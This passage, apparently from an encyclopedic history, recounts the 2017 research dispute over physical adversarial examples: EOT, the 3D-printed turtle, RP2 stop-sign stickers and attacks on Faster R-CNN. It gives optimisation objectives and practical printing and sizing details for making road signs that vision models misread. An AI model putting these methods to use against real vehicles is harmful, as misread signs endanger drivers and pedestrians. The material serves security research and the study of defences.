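Athalye then made the task harder by adding random rotations, shifts, noise and changes in average brightness to the random rescaling. The same method again produced a single image that fooled the classifier under all of them. He tested the image with new random transformations, so the result did not depend on the particular ones the program had used. Athalye and Sutskever also printed an adversarial image, which still fooled the classifier when they filmed the print with a phone.

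The Illinois group objected to how this image looked. In their October paper, Lu and colleagues accepted that the cat image made to withstand only changes of scale was slightly blurred, and that most people would not notice. The one made to withstand changes of both scale and orientation had "significant visible artifacts", and they thought few people would miss the tampering. They considered adversarial examples interesting only because the changes needed seem to be very small.

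The observation fits the four-pixel example, in which the attacker needs a larger perturbation to get the same effect with each additional view. It is less convincing as an argument about road safety, because a car that misreads a sign is in danger whether or not a passer-by would notice the alteration. In July the Illinois group had also used plainly visible perturbations to give the attacker the best chance. Visibility mainly affects how long an altered sign would stay up before somebody reported it.

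### The turtle and the baseball

At the end of October, Athalye published a much expanded version of the paper with Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, his colleagues in labsix, a student research group at MIT. They moved from flat pictures to solid objects. The attacker now controls the colours on an object's surface, and each *t* is a computer rendering of the object from a random position, against a random background. To prepare for printing and photography, they also varied the lighting, added noise, and scaled each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The scaling simulated the 3D printer's poor colour reproduction.

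labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) announced a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", and a baseball that it classified as an espresso at every angle. The counts in the revised paper are lower, though still striking. The researchers took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down:

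| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the classifier missed the target, it often chose a similar object, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The last column matters most for driverless cars, because one that mistakes a stop sign for anything else may not stop. If the photographs had been frames of a video, a majority vote across them would have included almost no correct answers.

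The simulated tests were larger. The researchers made 1,000 flat adversarial images and tested them at scales from 0.9 to 1.4 and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4 percent of the transformed versions. The average was 83.4 percent for 200 combinations of a rendered object and a target label, with the object turned to any angle.

The range of angles was therefore very wide, but the range of distances was narrow. In the renderings, the camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, a ratio of 1.2, the same as when a car drives from 12 m to 10 m from a sign. In December, Lu and colleagues described the turtle as an object that a classifier gets wrong from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance". That description is fair, and their July argument had rested mainly on distance. The July zoom test had covered a wider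 range of scale, but only with flat pictures.

### How far the reply reached

Athalye and Sutskever answered the Illinois group's open question for an image classifier by showing that an example can remain adversarial over a wide range of viewing conditions. Their result refutes the general claim that changes of view protect a model. They concluded that nobody should rely on rescaling, translation or rotation for protection.

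Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT to defeat defences that randomly transform every image before classifying it. Such a defence deliberately varies the image, as a car's motion already does, and in both cases an attacker who can estimate the range of transformations can average over it. The attacker can also counter Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the defender switch to another crop, as long as the attacker has sampled the new crop.

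The revised paper acknowledges that EOT offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and that it fails if the distribution is too broad or the permitted perturbation too small. Only an experiment can show whether a stop sign seen from 40 m to 5 m falls within those limits.

Researchers have since adopted the method widely. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, call it "the standard pipeline" for attacks on physical objects. Yuan and Zhang confirmed in reconstructed scenes that EOT widens a patch's range, but they also found that very strong EOT adds little to strong EOT. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective, while training on blur or camera noise alone achieved almost nothing.

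Their results also justify some of the Illinois group's caution about distance. Their printed patches, three of them on road signs, fooled a classifier in 61 percent of the nearly head-on photographs taken from 1 to 3 m, but in only 25 percent of those taken farther away. Tests that only warp a flat image, as OpenAI's digital ones did, can also be misleading. For close views at more than 45 degrees, such a test predicted a 60 percent success rate, but the real patches succeeded in 0.2 percent of photographs.

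OpenAI fooled a classifier with a cat that took up much of the picture, while Lu and colleagues had written about detecting a small sign in a street scene. Neither the July post nor either version of the paper included a test on a detector, a road sign or a moving car.

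## July to September 2017: altered stop signs that fool classifiers from a moving car

On 27 July 2017, three days after Athalye and Sutskever released their paper, researchers at the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, Stony Brook University and the University of California, Berkeley posted one about road signs. Eykholt and colleagues described the threat to physical objects as disputed, and cited both the Illinois paper and Athalye's cat. They worked with full-size signs and photographed them from the distances and angles of an approaching car. By September the paper also reported tests from a moving car, and Lu and colleagues name both kinds of test in their October reply. (The early versions listed Ivan Evtimov first, so the Illinois group refers to the work as Evtimov and colleagues'.)

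The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves. A UC San Diego notice about one of the researchers, its former student Tadayoshi Kohno, quotes them as having found "no publicly available classifier for U.S. road signs". They trained LISA-CNN on a collection of US signs. It distinguishes the 17 most common ones and correctly classified 91 percent of its test images. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and it correctly classified 95.7 percent of its test images. Both classifiers take images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

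### The RP2 objective, term by term

The group called its method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Like Athalye's attack on a single view, it looks for a perturbation *δ* that makes the classifier choose a target label *y\**. The version that Eykholt and colleagues published at the CVPR conference in 2018 gives the full objective:

$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \;\; \lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\left(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\right)$$

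The program searches for the *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible.

In the first term, the mask *Mₓ* is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the classifier's input. Multiplying the changes by it removes any outside the chosen area, so the attack never relies on altering the street behind the sign. The double bars measure the size of the remaining changes, and *λ* sets how much that size counts. Athalye had forbidden any pixel to change by more than *ε*. RP2 has no such limit and only penalizes large changes, so a few pixels can change completely if that lowers the rest of the sum enough.

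NPS is the non-printability score, which came from earlier work on printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. It penalizes colours that a printer cannot produce:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

*R(δ)* is the set of colours in the perturbation and *P* the set of printable ones. Suppose a printer could make only three greys, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. A grey of 0.5 in the perturbation adds the product of its distances from those three values to the score, which is 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0. A grey of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.05. The term therefore pulls the colours toward ones the printer can reproduce.

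The last term makes the pattern robust to changes of view. *J* is the same kind of loss as in the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker computes it for the target label and tries to lower it. *X^V* stands for images of the sign under varying conditions, and the program averages the loss over samples *xᵢ* from it. For the poster attack, the samples came from 34 photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. *Tᵢ* fits the perturbation to each photograph, so if the sign is turned, the perturbation is too.

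EOT uses the same averaging, but Athalye's program generated the views, whereas Eykholt and colleagues started from real photographs because they argued that synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects. In the published version they also cropped the photographs at random, changed their brightness and transformed them geometrically. The revised version of Athalye and Sutskever's paper objects that somebody has to take and prepare many photographs for each new object, which may be expensive or even infeasible. It adds that the approach does not clearly extend to solid objects, where the link between the surface colours and the camera's image is more complicated.

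Yuan and Zhang later found that nearly all of EOT's benefit comes from geometric changes. This suggests that the photographs helped mainly by covering many distances and angles, which a computer can also simulate, although real photographs do contain things that nobody would think to simulate. An attack built on a fixed set of 34 photographs could also fail at views between them, as OpenAI's attack on five fixed scales had failed at the scales in between. Random sampling avoids this risk. Testing the sign from a moving car is a good check for such gaps, because the car passes through distances that the attacker did not choose.

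### From a full poster to a few stickers

The simplest use of RP2 was a poster attack. The mask covered the whole octagon, and the researchers printed the altered sign at its full size of 30 inches, cut it out and laid it over a real one. They called this perturbation subtle. Lu and colleagues thought it looked like a faded stop sign.

A careful observer might still notice a poster over the whole sign, so the researchers also tried stickers that look like graffiti. The first stickers spelled "LOVE" and "HATE", above and below the word "STOP". They worked less well than the poster, and the researchers suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier.

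To find the influential parts, the researchers changed how the first term measures size. The L1 measure adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels, while L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one unit of change to pixel A raises the target's score by 3, one unit of change to pixel B raises it by 2, and the attacker needs to raise it by 6. The smallest perturbation that achieves this under L1 changes A by 2 and leaves B alone, while the smallest under L2 changes A by about 1.4 and B by about 0.9. L1 therefore concentrates a perturbation on the pixels that affect the score most. The researchers ran RP2 with L1 and a mask over the whole sign, looked at where the changes gathered, and ran it again with L2 and a mask of rectangles over those places.

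For LISA-CNN, this produced solid black and white rectangles, which the researchers called camouflage art. They attributed the solid colours to the small area, where each pixel had to change a lot to have enough effect.

The researchers then adjusted the stickers by hand. White areas on ordinary paper did not look fully white on camera, so they switched to photo paper. When they shrank photographs taken from far away or at a steep angle, the white of the stickers mixed with the colours around it, so they made all the stickers larger than RP2 had specified. The Illinois group had blamed the same kind of mixing for the failure of fine patterns. Eykholt and colleagues credit their success rates partly to these adjustments, so printing the program's output unchanged would probably produce lower rates.

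The classifiers' small input also made the patterns coarse. RP2 computes the perturbation on the classifier's input grid, and the attacker enlarges it to the size of the sign. If the sign fills the 32 by 32 grid, each pixel becomes a block about 2.4 cm wide on a 30-inch sign. With the camera assumed in the earlier table of distances, that block still covers a full camera pixel at 24 m. A pattern computed for YOLO's input of 448 by 448 pixels can be much finer, and would then disappear at a shorter distance.

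### Fifteen positions between 5 and 40 feet

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions. They used five angles from 0 to 60 degrees at 5 feet, three angles at 10 feet, and two each at 15 and 20 feet. At 25, 30 and 40 feet they took only head-on photographs. The target was "Speed Limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "Speed Limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier chose the target and also recognized an unaltered sign from the same position.

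LISA-CNN recognized the unaltered signs from every position. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of the Illinois print tests, in which YOLO had missed many clean signs. The table counts the photographs that each classifier assigned to the target label:

| Distance | Photographs | Poster, LISA-CNN | "LOVE/HATE" stickers, LISA-CNN | Art stickers, LISA-CNN | Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN |
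|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 ft | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 ft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 ft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25–40 ft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 15 | 15 (100%) | 10 (66.67%) | 15 (100%) | 12 (80%) |

The poster was the strongest attack, with average confidence of 81 percent in the wrong label, compared with 62 percent for the art stickers on LISA-CNN. The researchers also made a poster for a right-turn sign, altering only the arrow. LISA-CNN labelled that sign "Stop", the target label, in 11 of 15 photographs and gave it another wrong label in the other four.

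The graffiti stickers worked better at longer distances, whereas Lu and colleagues had expected attacks to weaken as the camera moved away. The stickers failed in four of five photographs at 5 feet and in one of three at 10 feet, but succeeded in all seven taken from 15 feet or farther.

In the head-on photographs, the attack worked better as the distance increased from 5 to 20 feet. At 5 feet, LISA-CNN gave "Stop" a confidence of 40 percent and "Speed Limit 45" 27 percent. At 10 feet, the speed limit led by 48 to 23 percent, and at 20 feet by 62 to 18. Angle could explain part of the overall trend, since the researchers photographed the sign at 45 and 60 degrees only from 5 feet. In the published version, Eykholt and colleagues suggest that mismatches between regions may have weakened this attack, but they don't explain why that would matter more at close range.

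The other attacks do not follow the same trend. The poster's head-on confidence fell slightly, from 86 percent at 5 and 10 feet to 71 percent at 30 feet and 78 percent at 40. The published version also includes a coffee mug with a sticker designed to make Inception-v3, the classifier that OpenAI had attacked, label the mug a cash machine. It did so in all eight photographs taken from 8 to 20 inches, but in only two of the six taken from 24 to 32 inches. The classifier did not recognize the mug in any of the photographs.

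With one photograph for each position, small differences may be chance, but the graffiti sticker results are clear enough to show that an attack does not have to weaken with distance. How its strength changes with distance probably depends on how coarse the sticker pattern is and which distances the attacker optimized for. The graffiti stickers also caused errors at the longer distances, which an approaching car reaches first, and this is the worse order for a majority vote. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a car at 20 mph needs about 19 feet to stop, so a car that recognizes the sign at 5 feet cannot stop in time.

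The stationary tests are less informative for faster cars, because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 14 m (46 feet) to stop, slightly more than the longest distance tested.

The GTSRB-CNN results are irregular in a different way. At an angle of 15 degrees, the classifier chose the speed limit at 5 and 20 feet with more than 90 percent confidence, but correctly chose "Stop" at 10 and 15 feet, with 75 and 90 percent confidence. The head-on photographs show no such gap. If the gap is real, it resembles the failures between OpenAI's five fixed scales, and a car approaching at that angle would classify a few frames correctly in the middle of a series of errors.

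### The drive-by tests

For the drive-by tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and began filming about 250 feet from the sign. They drove straight toward it at up to 20 mph, in a mostly empty parking lot, while a team member held the sign in place. They then cropped every tenth frame to the sign and classified the crop.

Eykholt and colleagues accepted the Illinois group's assumption that a car would combine several frames. They expected it to save computing time by classifying only some frames and then take a simple majority vote. They did not run a vote themselves, but reported how many of the sampled frames received the target label:

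| Attack | Classifier | Frames given the target label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 37 of 37 | 100% |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | 28 of 33 | 84.8% |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 28 of 32 | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognized the unaltered sign in every sampled frame of two drives. Sampling every fifteenth frame instead of every tenth did not significantly change the attacks' results.

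No reasonable majority vote over frames would have corrected the classifier's errors in these tests. According to the September version, the art stickers failed to fool the classifier only when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign, closer than the distances they were designed for. On LISA-CNN they failed in five frames over two drives, so in at least one drive they failed in no more than two. In that drive, a majority vote over the last five sampled frames would never have recognized the stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a car that close to the sign could no longer react in time.

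This was also the first test in the dispute in which a classifier misread an altered sign in a long run of frames from a moving camera. In the Illinois drive, YOLO had misread an altered sign in only two frames.

The sampled frames probably leave out the most distant part of the drive. If the phone recorded 30 frames a second, the 37 sampled frames represent about 12 seconds of video, in which a car at 20 mph travels about 360 feet, while two full approaches from 250 feet add up to 500 feet. In the most distant part, a 30-inch sign would be only about 10 pixels wide in the image of the camera assumed earlier. The tests give good evidence for the last hundred feet or so, but little for the distances at which a fast car first has to find the sign.

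The researchers compared the altered signs only with clean ones, so their success rates do not show how often a classifier would misread a sign with ordinary stickers of the same size. Quartz had suggested in July that a black marker and some poster board might do as much harm as a calculated attack, and mentioned a Tesla that had mistaken a highway junction sign for a speed limit of 105 mph. Random damage might well make a classifier miss a stop sign, but it is much less likely to produce "Speed Limit 45", one of 17 possible labels, in frame after frame. The calculated pattern therefore probably caused most of the effect.

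### Signs cropped by hand

Neither classifier had to find a sign, because Eykholt and colleagues controlled the cropping of every image by hand and then resized each crop to fit the classifier's input. In the published version, they explain that they did the cropping this way so that the altered signs would match the clean images they had given to RP2. The September version gives few details of this step, and Lu and colleagues complained that the cropping and resizing happened "by unspecified means".

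Cropping and resizing the images largely removes the effect of distance from a test. With the camera assumed earlier, a 30-inch stop sign is about 500 pixels wide at 5 feet and 62 pixels wide at 40 feet. After both images are cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 pixels across, the sign is the same size in each, and the pattern falls in nearly the same place. Even at 40 feet, the camera has recorded about twice as much detail in each direction as the classifier can use. The QR codes in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment had removed the effect of distance in a similar way.

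The success at every distance up to 40 feet is therefore weaker evidence about scale than it first appears. The tests show that a printed pattern can still work under real light, through a real camera and with small differences between hand-made crops, but not what happens when a program has to find the sign and draws its box too large or too far to one side. The Illinois group made this gap the main point of its October reply, and Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops.

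These were also white-box attacks, and the researchers designed separate stickers for each classifier. In September they still listed transfer to other models and attacks on classifiers with unknown weights as open questions.

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, an article for *Fortune*, noted that the researchers had tested no commercial driving system. He quoted their FAQ, where they wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". UC San Diego quotes another passage, in which they say that the work points to problems that future driving algorithms might have to address.

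The August version of the paper left attacks on detectors to future work, and the September version reported results only for the two classifiers.

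## October 2017: standard detectors still find the altered stop signs

On 9 October 2017 the Illinois group responded with a test of two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues ran them on the photographs and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had made of their altered stop signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones, although the same posters and stickers had made LISA-CNN classify the signs as "Speed Limit 45" in frame after frame.

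Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and called significance testing pointless, which is defensible for their main claim. The poster had fooled LISA-CNN in all 37 sampled frames, so if a detector reports the sign through most of the same video, the poster has clearly failed. An ordinary significance test would also overstate the evidence, because it would treat the frames as independent when neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

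Detection rates matter more for the claim that the detectors found altered signs as well as they found real ones. Suppose a detector first finds the real sign at 30 m and the altered one at 20 m. Both videos would show a box around the sign for much of the approach, but at 50 km/h the car would detect the altered sign 0.7 seconds later and have only 6 m left before it had to brake. Without rates for each distance, a reader cannot rule out a partial effect like this.

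The experiment also tested whether the stickers would transfer to other models. Eykholt and colleagues had computed them from the weights of two small classifiers, and the detectors had different structures, training images and labels. Any of these differences could explain why the stickers failed. The videos alone therefore could not show that detectors are harder to fool, so Lu and colleagues also gave several reasons why a classifier that receives a cropped sign is a poor stand-in for a detector.

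### What a tight crop does to slant

Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a photograph to the sign and resizing the crop largely removes the effects of viewing angle and distance. A sign turned by 60 degrees looks half as wide, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so a tight crop is twice as tall as wide. Resizing that crop to fit a square input stretches the sign back to its full width.

The stretching loses little detail at close range. With the camera assumed in the earlier table of distances, a 30-inch sign turned by 60 degrees is still about 250 pixels wide at 5 feet, and the classifier can use only 32. The photographs at steep angles were therefore an easier test than their angles make them seem.

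Cropping did not remove slant completely, however, so angle still affected the classifier's input, though much less than it affected the camera's image. In the 2017 version of *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues report that steep angles still left the stickers narrower after resizing, which was one reason they made the stickers larger. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew whether the attack could withstand changes of scale and view direction.

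### Thirty-two pixels

They also held that a classifier is easier to fool with an image of 32 by 32 pixels than with a larger one. But under the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed, a small perturbation has more effect when it can change more values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while YOLO's input of 416 by 416 has 519,168, so an attacker who relies on tiny changes should prefer the larger image.

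But the stickers were large changes. In a very small image, a few black and white rectangles cover much of what distinguishes a stop sign from other signs, and little fine detail remains to outweigh them. LISA-CNN was also trained on poor images, with originals as small as 6 by 6 pixels, according to Evtimov and colleagues. The Illinois argument is therefore plausible for stickers, though nobody in the exchange tested it by attacking the same classifier at two resolutions.

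The resolution advantage of detectors is also doubtful at the distance where a car must start braking. With the assumed camera, the sign is more than 32 pixels wide in YOLO's input only when the car is less than about 8 m away. At 14 m, where a car at 50 km/h has to start braking, the sign is about 18 pixels wide for YOLO and about 45 for Faster R-CNN. So for most of an approach, YOLO has fewer pixels on the sign than LISA-CNN had in its crops.

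### Boxes that shift around the sign

A person can crop a photograph exactly to the edges of the sign. A detector has to find its own box around the sign, and Lu and colleagues pointed out that detectors cannot estimate this box very accurately. A pattern on the sign therefore has to work even if the box is too far to one side or too large.

Intersection over union (IOU), the measure of how well two boxes overlap, shows how much room for error there is. Take a sign 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size that lies 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 too low. The two boxes share 90 × 90 pixels, so

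$$\text{IOU} = \frac{8{,}100}{10{,}000 + 10{,}000 - 8{,}100} = \frac{8{,}100}{11{,}900} \approx 0.68$$

Researchers commonly count a box as correct if its IOU is at least 0.5, and this one is well above that threshold. The table shows what would happen to the sign if a program cut out such a box and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, the input size of the two classifiers.

| Error in the box | IOU | Sign in the resized crop |
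|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Fills all 32 pixels |
| 10% too far right and 10% too low | 0.68 | Moves about 3 pixels left and 3 up |
| 20% too wide and too tall, same centre | 0.69 | Shrinks to about 27 pixels |
| 33% too far right | 0.50 | Moves about 11 pixels left and loses a third of its width |

Inaccurate boxes should be a serious obstacle to the fine patterns that the Illinois group printed in July, but a smaller one to stickers. If a pattern alternates between brighter and darker from one pixel to the next, a shift of three pixels puts a darker pixel wherever the attacker wanted a brighter one, and the perturbation pushes the score the wrong way. A sticker that appears as a rectangle 10 pixels wide still covers 7 of its original 10 columns after the same shift.

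The crop in the table resembles the regions that Faster R-CNN classifies in its second stage. Several of these regions usually overlap the same sign, each with a slightly different position and size, and the attacker has to defeat all of them. In YOLO, which does not crop the image, the sign moves relative to the grid cells as the car approaches, so the pattern's position also changes relative to the part of the network that must respond to it. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, who were outside the dispute, agreed in *ShapeShifter* (2018) that attacking a detector such as Faster R-CNN is "more challenging" than attacking a classifier.

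An attack is still possible. Athalye and Sutskever had already averaged over views that included random shifts and changes of size, and an attacker can treat errors in the box the same way. The attacker would probably need a stronger pattern, as with any wider range of views.

### The street around the sign

Eykholt and colleagues' classifiers received little except the sign, but a detector receives the whole scene. A post at the edge of a road might help it recognize a stop sign even if an attacker has altered the sign's surface, and the attacker cannot alter the road.

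The Illinois group had some evidence for this from July. Lu and colleagues had run YOLO on 100 photographs of unaltered stop signs, taken from the passenger window of a car, and it found the sign in 30 percent of them. When they cropped the same photographs close to the sign, the rate fell to 11 percent. They inferred that the background gives the detector useful information.

The sign's size may also be a cause, because cropping makes the sign fill the whole frame, and the street scenes used to train a detector rarely contain a stop sign that large. The results from printed signs support this second explanation, at least in part. When the researchers printed the cropped signs and photographed the prints from half a metre, YOLO found 65 percent of the unaltered ones. The prints had surroundings again, but not the original streets. YOLO may have needed some contrasting background and a sign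 of moderate size, rather than a road.

Whatever the reason, the July figures show that a tightly cropped sign is an unusual input for a detector, so results on such crops are weak evidence of how a detector will behave. By the end of December the other team, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), had accepted the general point. They wrote in a blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they process the entire image and can use an object's position and orientation in the scene. In their experience, an attacker had to simulate more physical conditions for a detector, and the pattern had to work wherever the sign appeared in the scene.

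### A sheet of errors near an ordinary image

Lu and colleagues added a theoretical reason to doubt that a robust pattern exists. Suppose a camera can view a sign from different horizontal angles *a*, vertical angles *b* and scales *s*, and let *T* be the operation that turns the sign's surface into the image seen from such a view. A good model *f* recognizes the ordinary sign *x* throughout some range of views. A robust perturbation *δ* would have to make the model fail throughout the same range:

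$$f\left(T_{a,b,s}(x)\right) = \text{stop} \quad \text{but} \quad f\left(T_{a,b,s}(x+\delta)\right) \neq \text{stop}$$

Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. As *a*, *b* and *s* vary, the images of the ordinary sign trace out a three-parameter sheet in this space. The images of the altered sign trace out another sheet, which lies close to the first if the alteration is slight. The model is right everywhere on the first sheet and wrong everywhere on the second.

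This is puzzling if you think of adversarial examples as rare, isolated errors among the images that a network handles correctly. A good search is enough to find one isolated error, but a continuous range of errors close to ordinary images would mean that the network has learned something quite wrong about stop signs. That is why Lu and colleagues thought such a pattern would be of great theoretical as well as practical interest.

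The puzzle is weaker on the linear account, in which the model's errors fill everything on one side of a boundary. A whole sheet of images can then lie on the wrong side as easily as a single image can. The attacker only needs a perturbation that keeps pushing the score in the same direction as the view changes. Such a perturbation may be difficult to find, but the idea is not paradoxical.

OpenAI's July results had also largely answered the question for classifiers. One of Athalye's images was misclassified at every zoom from 1x to 5x. Another withstood changes in four geometric parameters, namely scale, rotation in the plane of the picture, and movement in two directions. In neither case did a program first crop the object and restore it to a standard size, so the changes of view reached the classifier.

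In the larger test that Athalye and his labsix colleagues later published, Inception v3 correctly labeled only 0.9 percent of the transformed adversarial images, compared with 70 percent of the transformed originals. But the images were flat, and rotating an image in its own plane is different from viewing a sign at an angle. The turtle, which appeared three weeks after the Illinois paper, overcame most of this limitation by fooling the classifier as the camera moved around a solid object, though only over a narrow range of distances.

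A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across more views, so these extended regions of errors lie farther from the original image than an ordinary adversarial example does. The question was still open for detectors and real signs.

### The reply about classifiers and crops

Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had attacked classifiers and had never claimed to do more. They did, however, test whether their stickers depended on careful cropping. In the version of their paper published in 2018, they replaced the hand-made crops with pseudo-random ones that were certain to contain at least most of the sign. They used the art stickers, the more successful of their two sticker designs.

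| Classifier | Target label, hand crops | Target label, random crops | Any wrong label, hand crops | Any wrong label, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 87% | 100% |

The target label became less common on both classifiers, as expected from the argument about shifting boxes, but it did not disappear. LISA-CNN, which has 17 labels, still classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 70 percent of cases, and a badly placed crop alone is very unlikely to cause that. Coarse stickers can therefore still produce the target label when the box is considerably misplaced.

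The figures for any wrong label are harder to interpret. On GTSRB-CNN they rose when the signs were cropped less carefully, although misplacing a pattern should not make it more effective. Loose crops probably confuse the classifier even without stickers, and Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often it recognized clean signs in equally loose crops. The stickers may therefore not have caused all the errors counted in the 90 and 100 percent figures.

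The random crops addressed only part of the Illinois criticism. The program still resized each crop to 32 by 32 pixels, so distance had little effect, and the classifier still did not have to find the sign in a street scene.

#### Whether the stickers were ever meant for detectors

The disagreement about what the team had claimed resurfaced on Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security blog. On 19 November 2020, Shepherd (2020) reviewed the sticker paper and the Illinois reply together in *Three Paper Thursday*, and summarized the reply as showing a targeted success rate of zero percent against both detectors.

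That number is uninformative because neither detector could have answered "Speed Limit 45", whatever was on the sign. As Shepherd notes, the detectors had learned from the COCO image collection, whose 80 labels include "stop sign" but no speed limits. A meaningful measure would have been how often they still reported a stop sign, but Lu and colleagues gave no rate for that.

Ivan Evtimov, who co-wrote the sticker paper, objected in a comment below the post: "We never claimed these objects were adversarial to object detectors". He wrote that his team had cleared up this misunderstanding with the Illinois group, and that there was no reason to expect the attack to work on detectors. Shepherd replied that the post was not meant to attribute that claim to the team, and conceded that one of its sentences could be misread.

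Evtimov is literally right, since the 2017 abstract describes an attack on "two road sign classifiers". But he also cites the phrase "Visual Classification" in the title, which comes from the version published in 2018. When the Illinois group replied, the title still referred to attacks on learning models in general. The 2017 text also gave readers reason to make the comparison with detectors. In it, Evtimov and colleagues wrote that Lu and colleagues had found adversarial examples ineffective in the physical world, and they presented their own results as showing the contrary, with possible consequences for the safety of cars. The Illinois experiments they were contradicting had used a detector. In the 2018 version, Eykholt and colleagues say those experiments concerned detectors and explain that their own work concerns classifiers.

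The claim that there was no reason to expect transfer is also slightly overstated. In July, Lu and colleagues had printed 30 signs with perturbations computed against a classifier and shown them to YOLO. From 1.5 m, YOLO found 30 percent of the clean prints (about nine signs) but only 7 percent (about two) of those altered with the fast sign method. The sample is tiny, but it shows that testing the stickers on a detector was reasonable.

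Lu and colleagues wrote that the sticker paper never used the word "detector". That remark is unfair to the August version, which contains the sentence "We leave attacking object detectors to future work." It fits the September version better, since the future work listed there covers human observers, attacks without access to the model, transfer and defences, but not detectors. Lu and colleagues had probably read the September version, because they discuss the tests from a moving car.

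### From "no need to worry" to "currently"

The Illinois group had greatly narrowed its position in three months. In July, Lu and colleagues wrote in their title that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in autonomous vehicles, and argued that a moving camera would soon leave the range in which any perturbation worked. In October, they put "currently" in the title and argued mainly from the structure of detectors. They wrote that a pattern able to fool a detector would have to withstand changes of scale, angle, lighting and box position, and added, "There is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

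This was a reasonable claim about physical signs in October 2017. Eykholt and colleagues cite work from the same year that had fooled detectors with digital images, but neither OpenAI nor the sticker team had shown a printed pattern that did so from a moving camera. The lack of such a demonstration was not very informative, though, because the stickers in the October test came from an attack on classifiers, and much of the July attack on YOLO had targeted irrelevant outputs. Nobody in the exchange had yet computed a pattern to lower a detector's stop-sign score across many views and put it on a sign. Lu and colleagues did so themselves in December, attacking Faster R-CNN with patterns that also worked on YOLO.

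## December 2017: the Illinois group fools a detector itself

In early December 2017, Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai and Evan Fabry, three of the four people who wrote the July and October papers, published a successful attack on the detector Faster R-CNN. As they had proposed in July, they attacked only the stop-sign score. When they digitally added their patterns to video frames, the detector missed the sign in almost every frame. When they printed the patterns and filmed them, the detector missed the sign much less often, and only the most extreme pattern clearly worked.

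They described these as the first adversarial examples that fool detectors, which is too broad. In March, Xie, Wang and colleagues had altered ordinary photographs with perturbations too faint to see (*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, 2017). These cut Faster R-CNN's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, from 72.07 to 3.36. But they computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, which wouldn't work on a road sign because it can't be repainted for each frame of a car's camera. The December paper contributed a single pattern that worked across many views, and a printed sign that fooled a detector.

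### One texture in every frame

Lu, Sibai and Fabry took five frames from each of 22 videos of stop signs and marked the sign's eight corners in every frame. A program can use the corners to work out how the camera's position has tilted, shrunk and shifted the octagon, then map one shared picture of the sign's surface, called a texture, into each frame as the camera would have seen it. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that the method also allows for differences in brightness between frames.

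The program then looks for the texture *T* that minimizes

$$\Phi(T) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{b} \; s_b\left(I_i(T)\right)$$

where *Iᵢ(T)* is frame *i* with the texture mapped into it, *s_b* is the stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gives to box *b*, and *N* is the number of frames. The program uses the highest score in each frame because a single surviving box is enough for a detection.

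At each step, the program computes the gradient of this average, carries it back from the frames to the texture, and changes every colour value of the texture by the same small amount:

$$T \leftarrow T - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_T \Phi(T)\right)$$

They set *ε* to one brightness level. Kurakin and colleagues had used the same one-level signed steps in 2016, but on one image at a time.

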